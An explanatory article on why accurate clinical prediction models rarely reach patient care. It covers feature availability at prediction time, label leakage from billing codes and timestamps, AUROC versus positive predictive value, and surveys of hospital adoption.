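# Why accurate machine-learning models in health care often go unused: the problem of feature availability

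## What does a clinical prediction model need before it can score a patient?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors have used simple versions for decades, adding up points on paper. Newer models are built with machine learning, in which a program analyzes the records of many past patients to find which combinations of facts tended to come before an illness or death. Many of these models do well on stored records but are never used in patient care. One of the plainest reasons is that the facts a model needs are not available when somebody has to make a decision.

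Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which assign a patient to a class, such as "will deteriorate within 24 hours", or give the probability of that class. Each input to a classifier, such as age or heart rate, is called a feature (medical papers often say "predictor"). A feature is available if it exists for this patient, in a form the model can read, at the prediction time, which is the moment the model must give its output. A blood pressure on a paper chart is unavailable because no program can read it. Other features are unavailable because they are recorded too late. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, put a model that predicts death after surgery into live use at a university hospital in Los Angeles. They had to leave out the code for the patient's procedure because it became available only after the operation.

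### Four kinds of input

Hospital models take most of their features from the electronic health record (EHR), the software that a hospital or clinic uses to store and display patient data. Some features need their own equipment, as genomic features usually do. These measure a patient's genes or how active those genes are. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* (Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluates TriVerity, a test that measures 29 messenger RNAs, the molecules that carry a gene's instructions to the rest of the cell. The test uses them to estimate how likely a patient is to have a bacterial infection, to have a viral infection, and to need intensive-care treatment within seven days. It takes about 30 minutes on a dedicated instrument, and an emergency department without the instrument has none of the 29 features.

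Vital signs are bedside measurements such as pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which turns them into points, and a high total prompts staff to reassess the patient. Laboratory results are the third kind of input. Hilsden, Heitman and colleagues (2018) tested ColonFlag in *Prediction of findings at screening colonoscopy using a machine learning algorithm*. ColonFlag uses basic patient information and a complete blood count to identify people at raised risk of bowel cancer. A complete blood count is a common test that measures red cells, white cells and platelets.

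Chart text is what clinicians write in sentences, such as admission and progress notes. A program at the University of Wisconsin's hospital processes these notes and estimates whether an inpatient is misusing opioids. Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, described how they built it.

*The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement* (Benchimol, Smeeth and colleagues, 2015) defines routinely collected health data as data collected without a research question fixed in advance. For prediction models, it is more useful to restrict the term to data that ordinary care records anyway, such as vital signs and notes, without a test or form added for the model.

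Which tests are routine depends on the place. Putri, Sujana and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of ColonFlag as a Complete Blood Count-Based Machine Learning Algorithm*, describe ColonFlag as using routinely performed tests. That seems fair in British general practice, where *Full Blood Count Trends for Colorectal Cancer Detection in Primary Care* calls the blood count a common test. But a rural clinic with no laboratory may not have a blood count for any of its patients. The available tests also vary within a single hospital. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation*, point out that which tests staff order depends heavily on the patient's condition and on local procedure. A result that every intensive-care patient has may therefore be missing for most people on an ordinary ward.

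### From trigger to action

In live use, each prediction needs a trigger, which can be an event or a scheduled time. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford system of the same name that runs a model when a doctor signs an order for a blood test. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model in Amsterdam that runs every morning on the cardiology outpatients due that day.

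Next the program has to fetch the features. The EHR sends DEPLOYR the patient's identifier, and DEPLOYR uses it to query the hospital's live database for diagnoses, medication orders and earlier laboratory results. How current such data are depends on the route they take. In Los Angeles, the list of patients booked for surgery refreshed every 15 minutes, but the clinical features, which came by a slower route with more checks, refreshed every six hours.

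Before a model can use a live value, that value has to match its counterpart in the training data, with the same units, names and categories. Developers normally train a model on a research copy of the record, which other programs have already cleaned and rearranged. The match between live and training data can break without warning. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, used DEPLOYR to predict the outcome of a genetic test for blood cancers, and partway through their study an update to the EHR changed how it named medications.

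The opioid screener in Wisconsin converts the sentences in patients' notes into codes. Every 15 minutes, a script sends new notes to a language-processing program, which matches phrases to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. "Heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse" get different codes. The classifier receives only the codes.

Calculating the score is usually the easy part. The hospital then has to show it to someone. It can display the score in a column of the patient list, which a busy clinician may not look at, or use an alert that interrupts the clinician's work. The Los Angeles team chose a list of high-risk patients and asked the anaesthetist on duty to review it. The Wisconsin team chose an alert that appears when a clinician opens the chart of a patient whose score is above a set level and recommends calling in the addiction specialists.

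After the model scores a patient, someone has to act on the score. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,328 alerts during 157 hospital stays over eight months. In 34 of those stays, the patient got a specialist consultation directly through the alert. Clinicians dismissed most of the alerts and documented no reason for about nine in ten dismissals.

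### The finished table

A retrospective study, which uses stored records, skips nearly all of these steps. The researcher starts with a finished table that has a row for each past admission, a column for each feature and a last column for the outcome. The table includes values whose storage time, the moment they entered the record, came hours after the event they describe. It can also include label leakage, meaning inputs that carry information about the outcome that nobody would have had yet. Where a value is missing, the researcher can estimate it or leave the patient out of the study, which a clinician can't do.

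Corbin and colleagues measured how much this difference can reduce a model's performance. They took 12 models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, tested them on stored orders from 2015 to 2021, and then ran them in Stanford's live system for five weeks in early 2023 without showing anyone the output. They compared the results using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers call the C-statistic), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 12 models scored lower in the live system. The smallest fall was for calcium, from 0.80 to 0.79, and the largest was for sodium, from 0.79 to 0.71.

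Corbin and colleagues offer three possible causes for the drop in performance: the data had drifted since training, some features that looked accessible in the stored data were not accessible live, and the live data did not map cleanly onto the training format. They did not separate the three, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to feature availability, although the models did perform better for patients with more features available. Performance does not always drop in live use. The model that Kim and colleagues ran scored 0.76 on stored data and 0.77 live, although the live sample was small and the uncertainty ranged from 0.66 to 0.87.

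### Why a high AUROC does not make a useful alert

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show the limits of this with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then be advised against the more extensive operation. The division destroys calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 have the outcome.

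A hospital turns probabilities into alerts by picking a threshold and flagging every patient whose probability is above it. Three more measures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it doesn't flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and it is the measure that clinicians responding to the alerts will notice.

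In an invented example, a hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 200 die. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Invented example | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches 160 of the 200 deaths, but it flags 1,140 people to do so. Only 14% of its alerts are right, or about six false alerts for every correct one.

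Nothing is amiss with the model's ranking. A classifier that reaches 80% sensitivity at 90% specificity will normally have an AUROC of 0.85 or more. The trouble is that death is rare here, so a 10% error rate among 9,800 survivors swamps the true cases. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome:

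positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 2,000 of the 10,000 patients had died instead of 200, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,600 correct alerts out of 2,400, or 67%. The AUROC would stay the same because it does not depend on prevalence.

Models in use show the same pattern. Epic, which sells EHR software, supplies a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, very close to the invented case.

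Even those figures overstate the model's performance, because they use only one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, that was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and nobody can identify those eight hours until the sepsis has happened. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked the predictions hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

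Researchers disagree about whether the AUROC is misleading. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it is for early warning scores, because only about 2% of ordinary inpatients seriously deteriorate each day. They compare two sample scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and catches 85% of deteriorating patients, but at a workable threshold it produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which about one in nine is right. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70%, but it produces only six alerts a day, of which about one in three is right. Van Calster and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that there are no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading, because it measures what it is meant to measure, which is how well a model separates patients. They also hold that no AUROC is high enough to label a model useful. Both groups therefore agree that a hospital can't choose a tool on AUROC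 alone.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what staff must do when an alert arrives. Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept values well below 50% for early warning scores, since the follow-up is a brief assessment and a missed case can be fatal. According to *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, earlier work on such scores aimed for 10% to 20%, so the invented model would meet that target. Net benefit quantifies this judgement by weighing the gain from true alerts against the harm of acting needlessly. A nurse can check on 1,140 patients over 10,000 admissions without much harm, but moving all of them into intensive care to reach the 160 who will die would be much harder to justify.

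## How many published models reach clinicians?

Few published models reach the point where a hospital must choose an alert threshold. The exact number is hard to determine because nobody has a complete list of published models and hospitals rarely announce which ones they use. Researchers have instead sampled the medical literature and surveyed hospitals. The literature suggests that almost no published models are in use, but the surveys suggest that most hospitals use models.

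### Estimating the number of models

In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimated how many articles have presented a new model. They searched PubMed and Embase, two large indexes of medical research, for the years 1995 to 2020 and got 5,727,643 results. They screened 410 randomly chosen results from each year, 10,660 in all, and found 222 articles that presented a new model with more than one feature. Of these, 109 used regression, a long-established statistical method that gives each feature a fixed weight, and 113 used other methods, such as machine learning.

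To get from the sample to the whole literature, Arshi and colleagues used this formula:

number of model articles = (model articles in sample ÷ articles screened) × search results ÷ sensitivity of the search

Sensitivity here is the share of relevant articles that the search terms pick up, which earlier research had estimated at 98.2%. Applying the formula to all 26 years together gives about 121,000. Arshi and colleagues instead weighted each year by its number of search results and got 147,714, with an uncertainty range of about 125,000 to 170,000. Their figure is higher because the years with the most results tended to have the largest share of model articles. They then extended the trend to cover 1950 to 2024 and got 248,431.

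About 100,000 of those articles therefore come from years that nobody sampled, and the total depends on the trend having continued. Arshi and colleagues think the total may be too low because they counted only articles in English and their search terms predate the boom in machine learning. They also counted articles rather than models, and one article can present several models.

Only 37 of the 109 regression articles included the final formula. Without it, another hospital cannot run the published model even if it has every feature.

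### Following 109 articles after publication

In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) from the same group followed up the models in the 109 regression articles by going through 5,821 later publications that cited those articles. They looked for external validation, which tests the finished model on patients from another place or period, and for impact assessment, which examines whether using the model improves decisions, health or costs.

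By February 2022, other publications had externally validated models from 18 of the 109 articles (17%). Counting validations in the original article raises the share to 23%. Researchers who had not helped build the model carried out a validation in only ten of the 18 cases. Two studies assessed the impact of models from one article, six and eight years after it was published. Both reported a benefit, but neither was a controlled experiment.

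Some of the models were only a few years old, so these shares could still grow. To account for this, Arshi and colleagues estimated that a model had a 16% chance of external validation and a 1% chance of impact assessment within ten years of publication.

A hospital can use a model without publishing anything about it, so the team also emailed up to five authors per article and sent each two reminders. They got answers about 34 of the 109 articles (31%). For 17 of these, the author said that clinicians were using the model consistently or had done so in the past. The median number of sites was five, and the middle half of the answers ranged from one site to 347.

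Probably fewer than half of all published models are used. The share would be 16% if clinicians had used none of the 75 models without a reply, and 84% if they had used all 75. The true share is probably much nearer 16%, because authors whose models are in use have more reason to reply, as Arshi and colleagues acknowledge. Self-reports can also be wrong in either direction. An author may exaggerate, which would make even 16% too high, or may not know that a distant clinic has adopted the model. Models with and without replies had similar methods, AUROC and rates of external validation, but that does not show that clinicians used them equally often.

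There was little evidence to support the 17 models in use. Four were externally validated after publication, and none had an impact assessment. They don't seem to have been unusually accurate either. Their median AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the whole set, although only seven of the 17 articles reported an AUROC.

### Readiness in intensive care

All of those 109 articles used regression. For newer methods, the largest recent count comes from intensive care, where monitors and frequent tests produce more data than almost anywhere else in a hospital. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. It rated each on a nine-level scale of technology readiness that NASA devised and other researchers later adapted for intensive care.

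| Level | What the researchers have done | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Identified a problem, proposed a solution, built a model | 936 (74%) |
| 5 | Tested the model on data from a setting not used to build it | 302 (24%) |
| 6 | Run the model in real time without showing staff the results | 5 |
| 7 | Fitted the model into staff's work and checked that this is feasible | 5 |
| 8 | Tested whether the model is effective in patient care | 15 |
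| 9 | Made the model an established part of care | 0 |

The 12 blood-test models that Corbin and colleagues ran silently at Stanford would be at level 6. This is also the first level where a missing feature is bound to cause problems, because a team can work entirely from finished tables up to level 5. Only 25 of the 1,263 studies (2%) got past level 5.

Many of the teams had no live patient records to connect their models to. Of the 1,215 studies that developed a model, 562 (46%) used MIMIC, a public database of de-identified hospital and intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Researchers anywhere can get access to MIMIC and build a model, but they can't use the database to score current patients.

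Even the count of 25 more advanced studies overstates the progress of models that use vital signs, laboratory results or chart text, because 13 of the 25 analyzed images or video. Of the 1,238 less advanced studies, 403 tried to predict death, the most common aim in that group, but none of the 25 did.

External validation is becoming more common. The share of studies at level 5 rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024, while the share above level 5 rose only from 1% to 3%.

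Some intensive care units may use predictive models even though the review rated no publications at level 9. Berkhout and colleagues rated publications and did not follow individual models from one level to the next. A hospital that has finished testing a model and uses it every day has little reason to write another paper. The review also excluded models intended for use beyond intensive care, such as tools that score patients throughout a hospital.

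Reviews of other fields report similar results. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found no evidence of deployment in 159 of 169 studies, a prototype or similar tool in nine, and a model in real operation in only one. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (2026) reports that surgeons have adopted few models in routine practice, most of which rely on traditional statistics.

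### Searching for models in use

Other reviews have searched only for articles about models that hospitals have put into use. Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, screened 3,393 articles and kept 44. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, covered 2010 to the start of 2024 and included only models that predict whether a future event will happen. They found 37 articles describing 56 models.

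About a third of those 56 models were web applications that need someone to type in the patient's details. The kidney review warns against treating a web interface as evidence of clinical use, so fewer than 56 of the models in those articles may be in use.

In *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare the 37 articles about models in use with the estimated nearly 250,000 about model development, a ratio of one to about 6,700. The ratio shows how rarely researchers write about models in use. Most hospitals that install a model never publish an article about it, so we can't use the ratio to estimate how rarely clinicians use models.

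### What hospitals say they use

Surveys of hospitals avoid this problem. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a national survey for the US government's health technology office. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their EHR, up from 66% a year earlier. The figure was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from their EHR supplier, 52% had models from another company and 50% had developed their own. Hospitals could give more than one answer.

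Hospitals could easily count as users. The survey question covered any machine-learning or other predictive model that displays its output in the EHR or in an app launched from it. One model on one ward was enough, and so was an older statistical score such as APACHE IV, which estimates how ill an intensive-care patient is. A hospital would count even if its clinicians ignored the score. Hospitals also use models for billing and scheduling, but about nine in ten users had one that predicts risks for inpatients.

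Of the hospitals that received the survey, 51% answered it. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to reflect hospitals of all sizes and types, but weighting can't fully correct for any tendency of hospitals without models to reply less often.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the next year's survey.

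| Share of US hospitals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI integrated with the EHR | 71% | 57% |
| Use any predictive AI, integrated or not | not asked | 69% |
| Among users: from the EHR vendor | 80% | 74% |
| Among users: from another company | 52% | 68% |
| Among users: developed by the hospital | 50% | 55% |

The drop from 71% to 57% is weak evidence that hospitals switched models off, because the survey questions and the method of counting answers both changed. In 2025 the survey had separate questions about integrated and non-integrated tools. Richwine and colleagues also counted "don't know" as not using a tool, whereas Chang and colleagues excluded those answers. Together, the results from both years suggest that around 70% of US hospitals use some kind of predictive model and that the EHR vendor is the most common source.

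### How both pictures can be true

The literature reviews count articles or models, and the surveys count hospitals. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 models and hospitals adopt five of them. If 700 of 1,000 hospitals each use at least one of those five, then 0.5% of models are in use and 70% of hospitals use a model.

Actual use in the United States appears to be concentrated in this way. In the 2024 survey, 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals ran the market-leading EHR, which Richwine and colleagues identify as Epic's. About 90% of those hospitals used predictive AI, and about 90% of those users had models from their EHR vendor. Roughly 970 hospitals therefore had Epic's models, or about three in five of all surveyed hospitals that used predictive AI. The estimate is rough because it applies weighted percentages to unweighted counts.

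Epic's list of models is short compared with the research literature. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found outside tests of seven Epic tools, including those for sepsis, deterioration on the ward and readmission risk. Epic trains each model on data from a few hospitals and offers it to all its customers, who can run it as supplied or adjust it to their own patients.

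Exceptional accuracy does not explain why these models spread. Patel and colleagues pooled the results for the five that had more than one study. The deterioration index had the highest AUROC, at 0.79. The sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.65, although Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Many research models have better published results, but the comparison is unfair to Epic because those results mostly come from data much like the data the models were built on, and performance usually falls on other data.

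A vendor's model has a practical advantage because it runs inside the software that stores its features and displays its score. A university team with a better model has to find each feature in each hospital's records before it can score any patients. This fits the idea that feature availability decides which models get used but doesn't prove it, because an EHR vendor also has a contract with the hospital and a sales staff.

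About half of the hospitals that use predictive AI say they developed some of it themselves, and they may never have published those models. Richwine and colleagues suspect that much of the self-developed AI in their survey consists of commercial products that hospitals have modified. Neither survey recorded the models' names, so nobody can tell how many began as published research.

None of these counts shows why a model was dropped. Arshi and colleagues asked authors whether clinicians had used their models, but reported no reasons why models went unused. Berkhout and colleagues list possible barriers, including poor fit with staff's work and lack of funding, but did not measure how often each stopped a model. The hospital surveys cover the tools hospitals have and leave out any they tried and rejected.

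Deng and colleagues argue that in many studies nobody planned to go beyond a test on stored data, even when the stated aim was to improve care, so "dropped" may be the wrong word for these models. Such a model might depend on a feature that no hospital could supply in time, and its developers would never find out. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers can learn whether a model's variables are available at the point of care only by studying the place where it is supposed to run.

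## How can a feature in a research dataset be missing at the bedside?

A feature can have a value in every row of a research table and still be unavailable when a clinician needs the prediction. Ordinary care may never produce the value, or produce it only after the decision. Staff may measure it in time but enter it late or in a form that software can't read. Another hospital may code it differently. A particular patient may also lack a value that most patients in the same hospital have.

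### Six ways to lose a feature

Albu and colleagues describe more than 40 problems that arise when researchers turn hospital records into data for a model. They drew on earlier papers and on their own project at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium to predict bloodstream infections in patients with a central line (a tube into a large vein).

In a clinical trial, the researchers decide what staff measure and how, so trial data differ greatly from ordinary records. A model built on trial data can depend on something that nobody measures in ordinary care. Ordinary care doesn't include measuring the messenger RNAs that TriVerity uses, either. Hospitals also stop recording some items, sometimes to lighten nurses' workload. A dropped item still has values in the older rows of a research table but is missing for every new patient.

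Other features don't exist until after the decision. Every hospital database includes the total length of a patient's stay, but nobody knows it until the patient leaves. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. During an audit, the researchers found that their previous version had used the total length of stay. Longer stays were associated with more deaths, so this feature had given the model predictive information that was not available at 48 hours. They removed it and replaced all their earlier results.

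Staff can also measure something in time but record it late. A blood test has an order time, a planned and an actual collection time, and times for the preliminary and final results. A positive test for bacteria often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after the nurse took the blood. Manual observations can lag too. In one of Albu and colleagues' examples, a nurse enters a wound check at 10:13 and gives its time as 8:20. In another, a nurse completes a task at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the software fills in the scheduled time of 8:00. If a research table keeps only the 8:00 time, the value looks available three and a half hours before it was. Albu and colleagues suggest checking for columns in which a large share of the times fall exactly on the hour.

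A value can be in the record on time and still be unreadable to a program. A hospital may record an item in fixed fields in intensive care but as free text on the wards. Some EHRs calculate and display a score without storing it, so a program can't retrieve it. A laboratory may report a very high result for D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, as ">7650" because its equipment can't measure beyond that. A program that accepts only numbers may then treat a highly abnormal result as missing.

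Hospitals can differ greatly in how they code diagnoses. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared 59,298 admissions at a children's hospital in Toronto with 24,639 children's admissions at Stanford. It used the same blood-test cut-offs at both hospitals to identify conditions, then checked how often the record also contained the matching diagnosis code.

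| Share of children's admissions | Toronto | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| High potassium, by blood test | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| High potassium, by diagnosis code | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Low platelets, by blood test | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Low platelets, by diagnosis code | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Anaemia, by blood test | 35.8% | 46.4% |
| Anaemia, by diagnosis code | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The two groups of children looked fairly similar in their blood tests but completely different in their diagnosis codes. A model that relied on the code for low platelets would find it in about one admission in 12 at Stanford and one in 309 in Toronto. The codes were incomplete in both groups and in a third group of Stanford adults, capturing on average only about 20% of the cases that blood tests showed. A missing code is also harder to notice than a missing blood result, because the missing result leaves a gap in the table, whereas a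 model normally treats the absence of a code as the absence of the disease.

Coding can vary within one hospital as well. Staff may record a central line as "CVC" in one period and "central venous catheter" in another, and the kidney ward may log its dialysis catheters in separate software. A program that searches for only one of these names will miss patients.

Finally, a feature can be missing for a particular patient. Nurses may record some items less often at weekends. Doctors may check every surgical patient for delirium but few other patients. A patient who had blood taken the day before a planned operation may seem to have no results, because the hospital filed them under an outpatient visit.

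Such gaps add up when a model has many features. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, built models with up to 39 features from a US telephone health survey. If they had kept only respondents with a value for every feature, they would have lost 43% of the 2022 sample. In 2023 they would have lost almost 99%, because two of the questions had become optional for each state.

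### One patient at hour 6

To find out which values a model could have read, a researcher needs to know three times for each one. The event time is when staff took the sample or made the observation, or when the event described happened. The result time is when somebody first knew the value. The storage time is when the value entered the record.

In this invented example, a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. Six hours later, a model has to estimate her risk of needing intensive care. The table gives times in hours and minutes after her arrival.

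| Input | Event | Result | Storage | Readable at hour 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:05 | Yes |
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | last year | last year | last year | Yes |
| Creatinine, a blood test of kidney function | 1:00 | 2:10 | 2:15 | Yes |
| Heart rate from a monitor | 5:50 | 5:50 | 5:51 | Yes |
| Doctor's admission note | 2:30 | 3:20 | 3:20 | Only by a model that processes text |
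| Breathing rate, counted by a nurse | 4:30 | 4:30 | 7:10 | No |
| Lactate, a blood test that often rises in severe infection | 5:20 | 6:05 | 6:06 | No |
| Blood culture, a test for bacteria | 1:00 | 30:00 | 30:05 | No |
| Code for respiratory failure | 20:00 | 20:30 | a week after discharge | No |

If a researcher later builds a table from everything with an event time before hour 6, it will include the breathing rate, the lactate and the blood culture, none of which were available to the model by then. If the researcher also attaches the billing codes for the stay, which usually have no timestamp, the model's input will reveal the respiratory failure 14 hours before it happened. Keeping only data stored before hour 6 removes all four.

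Albu and colleagues recommend storage time for features but event time for outcomes. If a rise in creatinine shows that a patient's kidneys have been injured, the injury had happened by the time the nurse drew the blood, whenever the laboratory reported the result. Even the time of the draw is later than the injury. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that creatinine can lag hours to days behind the loss of kidney function, and timestamps don't show this delay.

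Storage times can mislead too, because many databases keep only the time of the last change. If a laboratory specialist gave the woman's creatinine result final approval at 7:00, the research copy may show 7:00, and the filter will then remove a result that her doctors first saw at 2:15. The reverse error is possible if somebody corrected the value, because the copy then contains a figure that nobody saw at hour 6.

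Where a dataset has no usable storage time, researchers can assume a late one. Albu and colleagues suggest treating a nurse's observation as available at the end of the shift, a drug order at the end of the day and a billing code at the end of the stay. The models in *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, which estimate blood results in intensive care, also exclude all relevant blood results from the current hour and the hour before, because these may not have reached the bedside yet.

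Albu and colleagues also propose a test of the finished program. The researcher runs the program on a complete past admission, then feeds it the same admission piece by piece, stopping at each prediction time. If the two runs give different features, the program uses information from later in the stay.

### Predicting death from billing codes

Billing codes show how much difference a late input can make. Trained staff assign these codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) after a patient leaves hospital, by reviewing the notes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could predict death in hospital from these codes alone.

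They used MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the Boston database, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. Death ended 8,417 (2.0%) of the admissions. Without using vital signs, laboratory results or drug data, they trained three common types of model on the earlier admissions and tested them on the latest fifth. The models' AUROCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of data.

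The most influential codes explain the result. In one model, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Doctors don't need a model to predict that a brain-dead patient will die, and these codes did not exist at the start of the stay.

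One influential code was for a superficial injury to the cornea, which is rarely dangerous. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff list minor complaints when a patient has nothing worse to list, so the code may have marked patients who were going to survive. If they are right, removing the codes for obviously fatal diagnoses would not be enough to stop the leakage.

The experiment shows that codes alone are nearly enough to identify who died. It doesn't show how much codes inflate the performance of a model that also has vital signs and laboratory results, because Ramadan and colleagues did not compare such a model with and without the codes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues made that kind of comparison with ten models that identified which of 442,067 survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 features, every model had an AUROC of about 0.89. When the team removed two features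 that often follow a heart attack (a diagnosis of heart disease or angina, and a chest scan), every model's AUROC fell to around 0.84. The positive predictive value, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, fell further, from about 42% to about 26%. Some of the removed information may have been legitimate, since angina can also come before a heart attack and the survey asked about everything at once.

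Ramadan and colleagues then looked at how often published models use billing codes. They searched for studies based on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted them by citations per year and worked down the list until they had 100 that built a prediction model. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as features, which the documentation of both databases warns against.

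Some of the 37 models may be less compromised than the ones in the experiment. Ramadan and colleagues recorded only whether a study used codes, not which codes mattered or how much. A code for diabetes, for example, usually describes a condition doctors knew about on the first day. But MIMIC supplies only the final list of codes, without times, so nobody can separate the diagnoses known on arrival from those made later. The US billing system has a flag for conditions present on admission, but coders assign it after they have assigned the codes, so it is also unavailable during the stay.

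Their main remedy is to filter every input by its storage time. They also want developers to fix the prediction time before building anything, and to ask clinicians and the hospital's data staff what each timestamp means. They want papers to include a short "variable availability statement" that lists the source of each group of variables, states the assumptions about its timing, and explains how these fit the intended use. A developer who wants diagnoses can take them from earlier admissions, if they haven't since been revised in a payment dispute, or from the list of current problems that doctors keep in the EHR, if its entries are timestamped. MIMIC has no such list, and the intensive-care team that had to discard its length-of-stay feature left out all of MIMIC's diagnosis codes.

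All of this evidence comes from MIMIC, so it covers only one Boston hospital and the researchers who use its data. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check the documentation, but they say they have no findings to support this.

### Why "use nothing from the future" is too simple

Common advice is never to let a model use information from after the prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues' findings suggest that many researchers would benefit from following it. Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, call this the "no time machine" rule and argue that avoiding leakage takes a more nuanced approach. They ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, or roughly how often the model makes them,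 from what point in time, and for which patients and decisions.

The same input can be legitimate in one model and leakage in another. A model that predicts on the first day of a hospital stay whether a patient will die can't use a laboratory result from the third day, but a model that runs at discharge to predict readmission within a month can. If a model runs every hour, the result is in the future for some predictions and in the past for others, so a researcher has to check for each run whether it was available yet. Davis and colleagues treat leakage as a trade-off and describe cases where it is appropriate and cases where it isn't.

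The rule also misses leaks that come from the way researchers assemble a dataset. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis dataset in which records run from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, and to the end of the stay for those who don't. Clinicians always know how many hours have passed since admission, but in this dataset a high number suggests that the patient never had sepsis. Even identification numbers can leak the outcome if researchers collect sick patients from one source and healthy ones from another, and number the sick patients first, because a model can learn that low numbers mean illness.

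Researchers can also use information from after the prediction when they choose which patients to include. For example, a team building a model for heart patients might select them by their discharge codes. Those codes don't exist on the day of admission, so the hospital wouldn't know which patients to run the model on. Albu and colleagues advise choosing patients by what staff know at the first prediction, such as the reason for admission or codes from earlier stays.

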